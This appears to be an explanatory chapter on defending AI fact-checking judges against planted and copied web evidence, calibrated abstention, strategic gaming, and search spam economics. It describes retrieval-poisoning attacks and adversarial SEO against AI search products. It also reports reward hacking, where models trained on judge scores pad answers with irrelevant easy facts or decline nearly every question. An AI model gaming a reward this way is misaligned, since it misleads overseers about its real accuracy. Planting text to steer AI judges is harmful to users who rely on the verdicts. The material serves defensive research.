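10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If a judge decides whether a claim is true by majority vote among five sources, each wrong 20 percent of the time, it would be wrong 5.8 percent of the time when the sources' errors are independent. If all five sources copied a single original, the judge would be wrong whenever the original was, which is 20 percent of the time.

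Partial copying can do just as much damage. If three of the five pages share an original, they always form a majority, so the error rate is again 20 percent and the other two sources make no difference. The judge does better if two of the three copies are deleted, because the majority of the three remaining independent sources is wrong 10.4 percent of the time.

The difference between independent and copied sources is largest when all the sources agree. An independent source is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so five that agree multiply the odds in favour of their answer by 4⁵, or 1,024, while five copies of one source multiply the odds by 4.

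Copies are common on the web. Spammers scrape other people's pages, networks like Pravda republish the same articles on many sites, and honest newspapers print the same agency report. Software can easily remove pages with nearly identical wording, but it has much more trouble recognising ten articles that each retell one press release in new words. A judge would have to work out where each page got its information and count those origins instead of the pages. The three defences below limit the influence of individual documents or groups of similar ones, but none of them traces origins.

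### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads ten passages together, one planted passage can affect how it uses the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means that a model answers with the help of retrieved documents.)

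RobustRAG prompts the model with the question once for each passage, and the model outputs "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. Software then counts how many of the answers contain each keyword. A keyword counts only once per answer, so one planted passage can add at most one to any count. Finally, the model answers the question from the keywords that appeared in enough answers, without seeing the passages.

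The guarantee is easiest to follow when there are a few fixed options. Suppose nine passages are honest and one is planted. If one option leads by at least two votes among the honest nine, the planted passage's vote can't change the result, whatever the passage contains and however much its author knows about the defence. Xiang and colleagues define certifiable accuracy as the share of questions that get a correct answer protected in this way.

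On multiple-choice news questions, a Llama 2 model had a certifiable accuracy of 69 percent, and its accuracy on clean data fell only from 79 to 78 percent. When a Mistral model wrote its own short answers, its certifiable accuracy was 38 percent, although its accuracy on clean data rose slightly, from 69 to 71 percent. AI judges usually choose from a few verdicts, so the multiple-choice result is the closer comparison. Each test had only 100 questions.

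Answers outside the guaranteed share may still be correct. With one planted false passage, the Mistral model answered 72 percent of the news questions correctly using RobustRAG and 16 percent without it.

The defence takes 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary answer. It also works better for short answers than long ones, because keywords lose most of a paragraph's content. With the defence, the Mistral model's quality score for biographies written from clean data fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. A second version of the defence, which combines the model's word-by-word predictions instead of keywords, scored 71.2. In their benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues found a larger performance loss for short answers too.

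A judge that reads passages one at a time can't check a claim that depends on combining two of them. RobustRAG can read passages in small groups instead. In one test, groups of three eliminated a 7-point loss of accuracy on clean data, but they also weakened the guarantee because one planted passage can spoil a whole group.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) loses less information by choosing which documents to keep and then letting the model read those together. The method also begins with one answer per document and drops any document that produces "I don't know." A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. Software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favor of the set with higher-ranked documents.

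In the example, two of five documents are planted. Documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with each other, as are documents 1, 2 and 5, so the method keeps the first of these sets. With 20 documents, there are only about a million possible sets, and a computer can check them all in milliseconds.

The method keeps exactly the honest documents if the contradiction detector never makes a mistake, honest documents never conflict, and fewer than half the documents are planted. The proof for an imperfect detector applies only when at most one document in five is planted, the detector's error rate is below a limit, its errors are independent, and there are many documents. In simulations with ten documents and an imperfect detector, the method still worked when about three were planted. Shen and colleagues used a detector that was right about 91 percent of the time on a standard test and 70 percent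 on a deliberately difficult one.

On clean data, the defence lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on news questions slightly, from 77 to 76 percent. When the top-ranked document was a planted falsehood, the defence raised accuracy from 45 to 70 percent. When the planted document was ranked last, it raised accuracy from 55 to 76 percent.

Using rank to break ties is the most debatable part of the design. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades making high positions hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Shen paper, had refused to rely on rank because people can manipulate it. Rank is probably a reasonable signal for popular questions, but it is weak in a data void, where a planted page can easily come first.

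A version of ReliabilityRAG for longer lists repeatedly draws small samples from 50 documents, choosing high-ranked ones more often. In one test, a Mistral model gave the planted answer about 22 percent of the time when the planted document ranked first and about 1 percent when it ranked last. The method also accepts a reliability score in place of rank, so an AI judge could use a maintained list of trusted sources.

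### Ten passages, three answers

Most retrieved passages may not contain the correct answer. When Shen and colleagues searched Google for three sets of questions, only 19 to 31 percent of the documents contained it.

Suppose three of the ten passages answer the question honestly and seven don't answer it at all. Planted passages then replace some of those seven. The passages that still don't answer drop out, which leaves the following:

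| Planted passages | Passages that give an answer | Planted share of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 7 | 57% |

One planted passage is a tenth of the passages the judge retrieved but a quarter of those it can use, which already exceeds ReliabilityRAG's limit of one in five. With three planted passages, the honest and planted sets are the same size, so the method chooses between them by rank, and even a perfect contradiction detector no longer guarantees the result. With four planted passages that agree with each other, a perfect detector makes the result worse, because the planted passages form the largest consistent set and the method discards all three honest ones.

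RobustRAG has the same limit. Xiang and colleagues state that useful passages must outnumber malicious ones, and that otherwise even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone. RobustRAG's certifiable accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

ReliabilityRAG's published results with several planted documents don't show this problem, because the researchers first replaced every unhelpful document with a rephrased copy of a helpful one. With four of ten documents planted, ReliabilityRAG got about 52 percent of news questions right, compared with 26 percent for RobustRAG. This comparison is fair, but a judge using real search results could tolerate fewer planted pages. The honest majority in the test also consisted largely of paraphrases, which wouldn't count as independent sources on the web.

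On an obscure claim, there may be no honest passage that answers the question. A single planted passage then wins unanimously, because every other passage yields "I don't know." A judge should therefore report how many passages support its verdict and how many gave no answer. It could also abstain when the vote is close. If an operator assumes that at most one passage is planted, an answer that leads by at least two votes would still be ahead without that passage.

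### Treating agreement as a warning

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both favour answers that many passages share. GuardRAG (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed for cases with many planted passages and treats close agreement as a sign of coordination.

It begins by retrieving ten passages instead of the usual five, to make room for more honest evidence. It computes an embedding for each passage and removes near-duplicates, meaning passages with a similarity of at least 0.98 out of 1. Next it groups passages that are unusually close together, setting the cut-off separately for each question. Every group of three or more gets a suspicion score:

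relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × compactness

Compactness is higher when the passages in a group are closer to its centre. GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest score and gives the remaining passages to the language model that writes the answer. If no group has three passages, it deletes nothing further. None of this requires extra calls to that model.

The method relies on planted passages resembling each other more than honest ones do. That held in the researchers' tests, where all the retrieved planted passages fell into a single group in 862 of 900 cases. The table shows how often a Llama 2 model gave the planted answer to questions that require combining facts, when three or five of the ten passages were planted.

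| Defence | Three planted | Five planted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 33% | 62% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 18% | 48% |
| GuardRAG | 3% | 6% |

GuardRAG did much better than the other two defences with five planted passages, as expected, because the other two need an honest majority. With GPT-4o, RobustRAG was hardly better than no defence in either case. GuardRAG's developers produced these figures and chose the planting methods.

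GuardRAG's main weakness is that it can mistake honest agreement between sources for planted text. Its accuracy was 90 percent with clean search results and stayed there when Jiao and colleagues added near-identical copies of correct passages, but it fell to 72 percent when they added paraphrases instead. The paraphrases were different enough to survive the duplicate check but similar enough to form a tight group, and GuardRAG deleted more than three passages per question on average. Its developers also acknowledge that the method is unreliable when there are only a few planted passages, because the pattern is too weak.

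The detector TRACE has the same weakness. About 40 percent of its false alarms on clean results pointed to the correct answer, according to Chen and colleagues. After an alarm from either method, an operator would do better to let the judge keep the passages while checking where the pages came from.

### What models find convincing

An AI judge without these defences reads conflicting passages and decides. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models of that time did this. They collected real web passages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model agreed with it. They ran each pairing in both orders because models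 can favour a passage because of where it appears.

Relevance to the question had the largest effect on a passage's win rate. Small edits that made a passage look more relevant raised it substantially, even though they added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered it. Early search engines had much the same weakness when they rewarded pages for matching the query.

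Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was from 1 to 5, but the ratings had little to do with which passages the models favored. An auditor who asks a judge how persuasive it found each source may therefore learn little about how it reached its verdict.

The researchers didn't tell the models where the passages came from, so these results don't conflict with Schuster and colleagues' later finding that models favour passages from government agencies and newspapers. The models were also much weaker than current ones. GPT-4 was the strongest, and the others included Llama 2.

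### Evidence that models retrieve but don't use

Newer models still sometimes miss evidence that their searches return. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with 225 facts that had changed since the models' training data ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. In some of the tests, a model had to check a claim, as an AI judge does. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

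When Luna used its own search tool, it answered without opening a page 53.6 percent of the time. To compare models fairly, the researchers also gave seven model setups the same fixed search results. When the models opened no page, 6.4 percent of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3 percent when they opened a page and cited it. Citations that contradicted the answer were also more common, at 6.4 percent compared with 2.3 percent. The cases may have differed in other ways, so these figures don't prove that opening pages prevents errors.

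A smaller experiment gives better evidence that reading the source page reduces errors. When the model Gemma 4 had to find the right page itself, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims, all without opening a page. When Walters and colleagues gave it the page, it endorsed none. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved only from 16 errors to 8 on 49 claims. An operator could reduce this kind of error in a judge like VeriScore by making it fetch the pages that decide a verdict.

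The researchers also looked inside three models to see why some errors remained even when the models were given the page. They measured how strongly each layer favoured a player's old and new clubs. When two of the models answered wrongly, the page had put the new club ahead partway through the calculation, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. These measurements describe the failure but don't establish its cause.

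Irrelevant or conflicting pages cause another kind of error. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, studied the wrong answers of two leading models from early 2026, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They reran each failed question with only the documents that contained the answer. If the model succeeded, but failed again when they put the other documents back, they concluded that those documents had distracted it. Distraction was the main cause of failure, ahead of searches that didn't find the evidence.

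A simple rule such as "believe the newest page" isn't enough to resolve conflicts between sources. Hu and colleagues found that most distracting pages in earlier tests were merely out of date, which made that rule look better than it is. They added newer pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the question was about the world, and unreliable pages that repeated an old claim under a new date. A judge needs to check what period and place a page covers, and when its information first appeared, before it counts the page toward its verdict.

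### Two thresholds and an error limit

No method of combining sources can settle a case when the evidence isn't there, so a judge also needs a rule for when to abstain. Badshah and colleagues use two uncertainty thresholds. The judge first rules from memory, and the system measures the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false." If the uncertainty is below the first threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web, and the judge rules again using three results. If its uncertainty is below the second threshold, that verdict stands. If not, the judge abstains and the case goes to a person.

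The researchers set the thresholds using calibration cases, for which they already know the correct verdict. For each pair of thresholds, they count the verdicts the judge would have issued, m, and how many of those were wrong, w. The observed error rate, w/m, could be low by luck, so they calculate an upper limit, R, with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. R is the error rate at which the chance of seeing w or fewer errors in m cases is 5 percent. They choose the thresholds that let the judge rule on the most cases while keeping R below the operator's target.

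For example, 13 errors in 100 verdicts give an upper limit of about 20 percent. With no errors in m verdicts, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), so a 20 percent target requires 14 verdicts and a 5 percent target requires 59.

The next table shows how many answers a small judge, Qwen3-8B, could rule on at different targets. Another copy of the same model wrote the answers, and the columns cover four standard sets of factual questions.

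| Highest acceptable error rate | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 2% | 87% | 4% |
| 15% | 91% | 24% | 100% | 49% |
| 20% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 74% |

The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. But at a 5 percent target, none of the four judges ruled on more than 21 percent of the answers in any set. The largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, and a stronger model would probably do better. Even so, an operator who can tolerate few errors should expect to send many cases to people.

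The guarantee covers only a pair of thresholds chosen in advance. Trying many pairs and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen pair looks good by chance, and Badshah and colleagues offer a more cautious version that corrects for this. The limit is also an average over all the verdicts the judge issues, so a judge could meet a 20 percent target overall while being wrong about half the time on one subject.

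### When the guarantee stops applying

Like an opinion poll, calibration generalizes from a sample, so the judge's errors in that sample are informative about new cases only if the new cases come from the same population. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches and found that ordinary changes in search results needn't break this. It depends on whether the judge's error rate changes.

Someone who plants text can change the error rate on purpose. Suppose a judge is wrong in 18 percent of its verdicts during calibration, which meets a 20 percent target. Planted text then reaches one verdict in ten, and the judge gets 80 percent of those wrong. The overall error rate becomes

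0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.242

or about 24 percent. The calibration calculation was correct, but it described the evidence before anyone had planted text in it.

The second threshold may miss these cases because planted text can make a judge more certain, as it did with the search agents in the Salesforce experiment. The abstention rate could then fall, and the operator might welcome the drop.

Changing the system under review also invalidates the calibration. Badshah and colleagues state that a new answering model, judge, or task requires a new calibration. A developer who uses the verdicts as a training reward changes the answering model continually.

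Reference answers can go out of date. Hu and colleagues examined mistakes in the reference answers to their test questions and found that in 76 percent of cases the correct answer had changed since the reference was written. An operator who recalibrates with old answers could penalise a judge for a correct verdict.

Operators can watch for these changes by having people check a random sample of recent verdicts, including confident ones. The same formula gives an error limit for the period the sample covers. Reviewers need to look for their own evidence, because the pages the judge cited may be planted. A random sample can also miss planted text on a narrow subject, so it makes sense to take separate samples from the subjects where someone would gain most from a wrong verdict.

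## What happens when authors adapt to the checker

An operator measures a judge's error rate on evidence that people produced before they knew how the judge works. Once they know what makes a claim pass, some will change their pages and answers to suit the judge. Training a model on the judge's scores has a similar effect, even if nobody is trying to fool the judge.

### A rule that everyone can see

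Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury announces a rule f that accepts or rejects each case. Contestant sees the rule and can change a case from x to y before Jury applies it, at a cost of c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that gives the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Jury wants to give each case the decision it deserved before anyone changed the case. In the paper's opening example, a school considers how many books applicants have at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who find out can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

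Suppose an AI judge accepts any claim with at least one supporting source. Every true claim has a genuine source and no false claim does, so the judge makes no mistakes until people learn the rule. Getting a claim accepted is worth 1 to the person making it, and each fake source costs 0.25. That person can buy up to three fakes at a profit and breaks even with four. To keep false claims out, the judge has to require five sources, since five fakes cost 1.25.

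This makes things harder for honest authors. The table shows what happens to ten true claims. Two have one genuine source, three have two, three have four, and two have six. The last column is the average cost of bringing a true claim up to the required number of sources.

| Sources required | Cost of faking all of them | Is a false claim worth faking? | Average cost per true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
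| 1 | 0.25 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.175 |
| 4 | 1.00 | Breaks even | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.25 | No | 0.50 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the quantity in the last column the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule that is more accurate against gaming than the best ordinary rule must increase this burden. Requiring three sources is the worst choice in this example because it burdens honest authors without keeping out any false claims. In practice, some people can fake sources more easily than others, so each additional required source would probably keep out a few false claims.

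The standard solution to the game assumes that honest authors also fake sources. If the judge requires five sources, honest authors buy up to four fake ones each, and the judge again accepts every true claim and rejects every false one. Most honest authors wouldn't do this. If none of them do, the judge rejects eight of the ten true claims.

Milli and colleagues also show that the burden can fall mostly on already disadvantaged groups, using American credit scores as an example. The equivalent for an AI judge would be true claims about subjects few people have written about, such as small towns or very recent research. Milli and colleagues recommend setting the bar somewhere between ignoring gaming and maximising accuracy.

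### Making the rule harder to game

A judge can also rely on different evidence instead of demanding more. Hardt and colleagues' method weights each feature by how hard it is to change. They tested it on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. A spammer can add words to a review with almost no effort, but removing a web address or phone number defeats the review's purpose.

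The researchers simulated spammers who adapted to each rule. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming, and when it was given somewhat inaccurate estimates of what gaming costs spammers. Combining the two methods often worked better still. But no real spammers took part, and the researchers chose the costs themselves, describing the values as rather arbitrary. The results are another reason for an AI judge to prefer evidence that is hard to fake over a count of pages that agree.

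*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as missing from the usual model. Suppose the judge goes back to requiring one source, but an audit catches one fake in five and gives its author a penalty of 4. A single fake's expected cost is now 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.05, which is more than passing is worth. Honest authors face no penalty unless the audit wrongly accuses them.

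Keeping the rule secret is a weaker protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that details can leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Anyone who can submit many claims to a judge can work out its rule this way. An operator also can't always calculate the best rule in advance. Hardt and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, this is computationally intractable for some models of how much effort adapting takes. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can be hard even to find a rule that no small change would improve.

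### How authors respond to rankings

Search engines traditionally rank pages by their estimated probability of being relevant. This is the best order if the pages stay the same, but authors rewrite their pages after seeing how they rank. Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, prove that ranking by relevance can then serve users worse than another method. In some cases, adding randomness to the ranking gives better results overall.

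Suppose 60 percent of searches are about cameras, 40 percent are about lenses, and everyone reads only the top result. An expert can write either a superb page about cameras, with a relevance of 1 for cameras and 0 for lenses, or a mediocre page about both, with a relevance of 0.5 for each. A rival's page has a relevance of 0.4 for each.

If the engine ranks strictly by relevance, the mediocre page ranks first in every search, while the superb page would rank first only in the 60 percent about cameras. The expert therefore writes the mediocre page, and the average relevance of what people read is 0.5. If the engine instead chooses at random whenever two pages are within 0.2 of each other in relevance, the mediocre page would rank first in only half of all searches, so the expert does better with the superb page. Average relevance rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.76.

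Nobody in this example is a spammer, but a judge's evidence pool can still get worse because honest writers cover whatever ranks well. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, likewise argue that authors' incentives have consequences far beyond spam.

Ranking by relevance can also keep pages changing indefinitely. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) studies authors who want to rank first without straying too far from their original documents. Under relevance ranking, these authors often never reach a point where nobody could gain from another change. The paper shows that this instability harms users over time and proposes two families of ranking rules as alternatives. More recent work, such as *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), also considers how varied the resulting documents are. It assumes that authors know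 exactly how the ranking works, which makes the mathematics clearer but is rarely true of real search engines.

When authors don't know the ranking rule, the obvious strategy is to copy whoever is winning. In *Information retrieval meets game theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) studied competitions in which authors revise their documents after each ranking, and analysed authors who want to limit how much they could lose by guessing the rule wrong. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) summarises the result: if everyone imitates the documents that ranked highest before, nobody has a reason to switch to another strategy. It also cites some evidence from both studies that authors treat an unknown ranking rule as having a peak, so that adding more of a feature helps up to a point and then hurts, as is often the case with keyword stuffing.

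When writers imitate whichever page ranks first, they fill the evidence pool with copies of it, which is a problem for any judge that counts agreeing sources. The writers may have been thinking only about search traffic, but the judge's error rate rises just as it would if someone had planted the copies.

### When everyone manipulates

Competing sites can end up worse off when they all manipulate the same AI system. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested this on the AI search products Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They invented four competing products, asked for a recommendation among them, and varied how many of the products' pages were written to manipulate the answer.

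A seller generally did better by manipulating than by staying honest, whatever the others did. But when many pages were manipulative, all the products were recommended less often than when none were, which makes this a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Perplexity, running Claude 3 Opus, often refused to recommend anything when several pages were manipulative.

The researchers found a similar pattern when models chose among news plugins (add-ons that fetch articles). When several plugins included self-promotion, Claude 3 Opus went back to a neutral plugin that combined several sources, or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin, so developers of the other plugins always had a reason to promote them, even though the models chose those plugins less often overall.

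These systems date from early 2024, and Microsoft has since added protections to Bing. The queries also told the search engines to look at the researchers' own site, so the figures don't describe ordinary searches. But the incentives don't depend on those details. If an AI judge abstains when it sees several manipulated sources, each manipulator loses, but so does an honest author whose claim needed a verdict, and human reviewers get more work.

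### Training a model on the judge's scores

Developers can use a retrieval-based judge to train models to make fewer false statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, does this with VeriScore. The model writes four answers to each training question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A later study calls the method FactGRPO. The reward for a properly formatted answer is

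S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

T is the number of claims in the answer, and S is the number of those claims that the search supported. J is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This slightly favors longer answers. At 90 percent precision, an answer with 10 claims scores 9/11, or 0.82, and one with 40 claims scores 36/41, or 0.88. Even with six unsupported claims, the 40-claim answer scores 0.83, which is higher than the 10-claim answer with only one.

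Padding an answer with general facts that are easy to confirm has a larger effect. If the search supports 5 of 10 claims, the first term is 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten of these facts raises it to 15/21, or 0.71, although the original mistakes are still there. Ordinary precision would rise too, from 50 to 75 percent.

The researchers saw this in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They then tested different versions of the reward on a model with 8 billion parameters. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

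| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| First term and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| First term and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the highest precision and the least helpful answers. A developer who looked only at precision would have chosen it. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. With the reward for accuracy and relevance, precision was about six points lower, but GPT-4o preferred the answers to the original model's. AI judges made all these measurements, and the researchers did not have people check them.

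### The October 2026 reproduction

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce FactGRPO and four other methods. None of the published results held up in full. On shared tests, none of the methods substantially improved on the original model.

Amatya and colleagues' reproduction of FactGRPO is weak evidence against the published gains. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper, but the reproduction ran 400 training steps instead of about 3,700 and trained a small add-on instead of the whole model. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that they ran only a tenth of the training.

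They also found that 36 percent of the trained model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and concluded that the model was exploiting the reward. In one case, the model said it had no information on a garden designer called Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. It came from a run without the relevance term, but that term adds at most 0.1, so an off-topic answer could still score well when the term is included.

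The 36 percent figure doesn't show that training caused the padding. Across all the methods that produced long answers, the share of biographies with irrelevant claims ranged from 36 to 46 percent, so FactGRPO was at the low end. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the original model's precision by 6.8 points and the trained model's by only 4.1. The filter was also too strict. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with only 55 percent of the removals. The original paper has better evidence that the reward encourages padding, because it compared models trained with different rewards.

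The evidence pool affected the scores more than the training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers, and the methods' ranking changed. Training on these scores rewards a model for statements its judge can find evidence for, which may exclude true but obscure ones. When humans checked VeriScore's verdicts, 97 percent of its acceptances were correct, but only 65 percent of its rejections were.

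### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a binary reward. Before training, they search the web using a reference answer to each question and save up to ten pages. During training, software picks the passages from those pages that best match the model's answer. A second model reads the whole answer with these passages and looks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if the second model finds none and 0 otherwise.

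They trained two models from the Qwen3 family and compared the result with training on VeriScore. For the larger one, with 8 billion parameters:

| | Original model | Trained on VeriScore | Trained on the binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

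With the binary reward, the model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims it dropped were mostly false. The researchers stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10 percent, which may have helped preserve the model's other skills. Amatya and colleagues didn't include this method in their reproduction.

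The binary reward removes the incentive to pad answers. Once an answer has no contradictions, adding a true claim can't raise its score, but adding a false one can reduce it to zero. Suppose each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true, errors are independent, and the second model catches every error. An answer with 10 claims passes 35 percent of the time, and one with 40 claims passes 1.5 percent of the time. By contrast, FactGRPO's first term gives the longer answer the higher score.

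A pass-or-fail score isn't enough by itself. Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore to pass or fail with a threshold of 0.5, and the model's answers still became less helpful. Another version rewarded the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, and the model produced correct but less relevant statements. A third rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the judging model scored higher.

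A binary reward gives the model less information. Training compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when they all pass or all fail. *Only Say What You Know* describes the signal as sparse but robust.

### What the binary reward leaves in place

The binary reward encourages a model to avoid answering unless it is certain. "I don't know" contradicts nothing and always scores 1, while an attempt with probability p of being right scores p on average.

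A penalty for moving too far from the original model prevents this. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, it declined to answer 55 percent of a set of questions, most of them about obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22 to 40 percent.

KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, shows how easily this can go wrong. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, so it scores better by declining whenever p is below two-thirds. In some reproduction runs, the model came to decline almost every question, although careful settings prevented this. The published KnowRL model raised its reported accuracy on 500 questions from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, but that figure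 excludes the questions it declined, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

The binary reward also lets through false claims that the evidence doesn't mention. The VeriScore study found that search results seldom contradict a claim outright, so an invented detail about an obscure person would usually pass. Chen and colleagues discarded questions with fewer than three saved pages, which reduced this problem in training but meant the model never practised on the subjects with the least evidence. The model didn't seem to exploit the gap much, since unsupported claims still fell in the final tests, which required support for each claim.

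Wrong evidence does more damage under an all-or-nothing scoring rule. If one planted passage contradicts one true statement, a correct answer scores zero. Choosing the pages before training prevents the model from influencing which pages the web search returns, but it doesn't make those pages accurate.

### Where the comparison with spam holds

A spammer who stuffs a page with keywords and a model that pads an answer with easy facts both raise a score that is supposed to measure something else. Some of the solutions are also similar. BM25 reduced the benefit of repeating a word, and the binary reward removes the benefit of adding facts to an answer that already passes.

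The mathematics is also similar. Hardt and colleagues' Contestant maximises the value of passing minus the cost of changing. Chen and colleagues' training maximises

reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Making β too small is like making fakes too cheap. But a developer can choose β, while a search company has much less control over what spam costs.

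The comparison fails on intention, because a spammer usually knows that a page is misleading, while a model in training need not intend anything or even represent that a judge exists. If one of four answers happens to contain padding and scores higher, training makes padding more likely, and after thousands of repetitions the model may pad routinely. Some models might come to plan around a judge, but the results of these experiments can be explained without assuming that.

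Threatening to remove a site can deter its owner, but threats can't deter a model that isn't weighing consequences, so the developer has to change the reward. The developer should also keep at least one measure out of training to detect side effects. In the FactGRPO tests, GPT-4o's preferences served as that measure and revealed a problem that precision didn't show.

A model in training also gets feedback much faster than a spammer, who may wait days to see whether a page moves up in the search results. The model gets a score for every answer, so it can find small weaknesses in a judge that no person would have noticed or bothered to exploit.

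Unlike a spammer, the model in these experiments could change only its answers, not the evidence. An agent could change both if a developer trained it with the ability to post on pages its judge searches. If a post happened to help an answer pass, training could reinforce posting, just as it reinforced padding.

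## The economics of search spam

Most search spammers want to make money, and they stop when spam is no longer profitable. Defenders can therefore succeed by making spam less profitable, even if they don't catch every page. Between 2011 and 2014, researchers published several studies of how well search companies, brand owners and the police had done this.

### When spam pays

Spam is profitable if

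v × n > c + pF

Here v is the spammer's gain from each decision the spam affects, such as a purchase, and n is the number of decisions affected before someone removes the spam. Creating and placing the content costs c, and the spammer faces a penalty of F with probability p.

In an example with invented numbers, a spammer spends $2,000 on pages that send 500 visitors a day to a shop. One visitor in 200 buys something, and each sale earns the spammer $40, so the pages bring in $100 a day. A 5 percent chance of losing $10,000 in a lawsuit adds an expected $500 to the costs. The campaign breaks even after 25 days, so the spammer makes $1,500 if the search engine removes the pages after 40 days and loses $1,000 if it removes them after 15.

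Now suppose a court closes the shop on day 15 but leaves the pages in the search results. The spammer opens a new shop for $100 and points the pages at it. After another 15 days, the campaign has earned $3,000 against costs of $2,600 and is profitable again. Closing the shop achieved little because the shop was only a small part of the campaign's cost.

### Hacked sites and unlicensed pharmacies

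Building a good reputation with a search engine is slow, so some spammers hacked sites that already ranked well. *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2011) describes how these sites redirected visitors who arrived through drug searches to online pharmacies. Cloaking hid the redirection from the sites' owners.

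Over nine months in 2010 and 2011, the researchers sent Google 218 drug-related searches a day and followed the links in the top 64 results. About a third of the results were hacked pages that redirected visitors to pharmacies. In the first six months, the results also included 2,129 sites that the researchers classed as unlicensed pharmacies, but only nine licensed ones.

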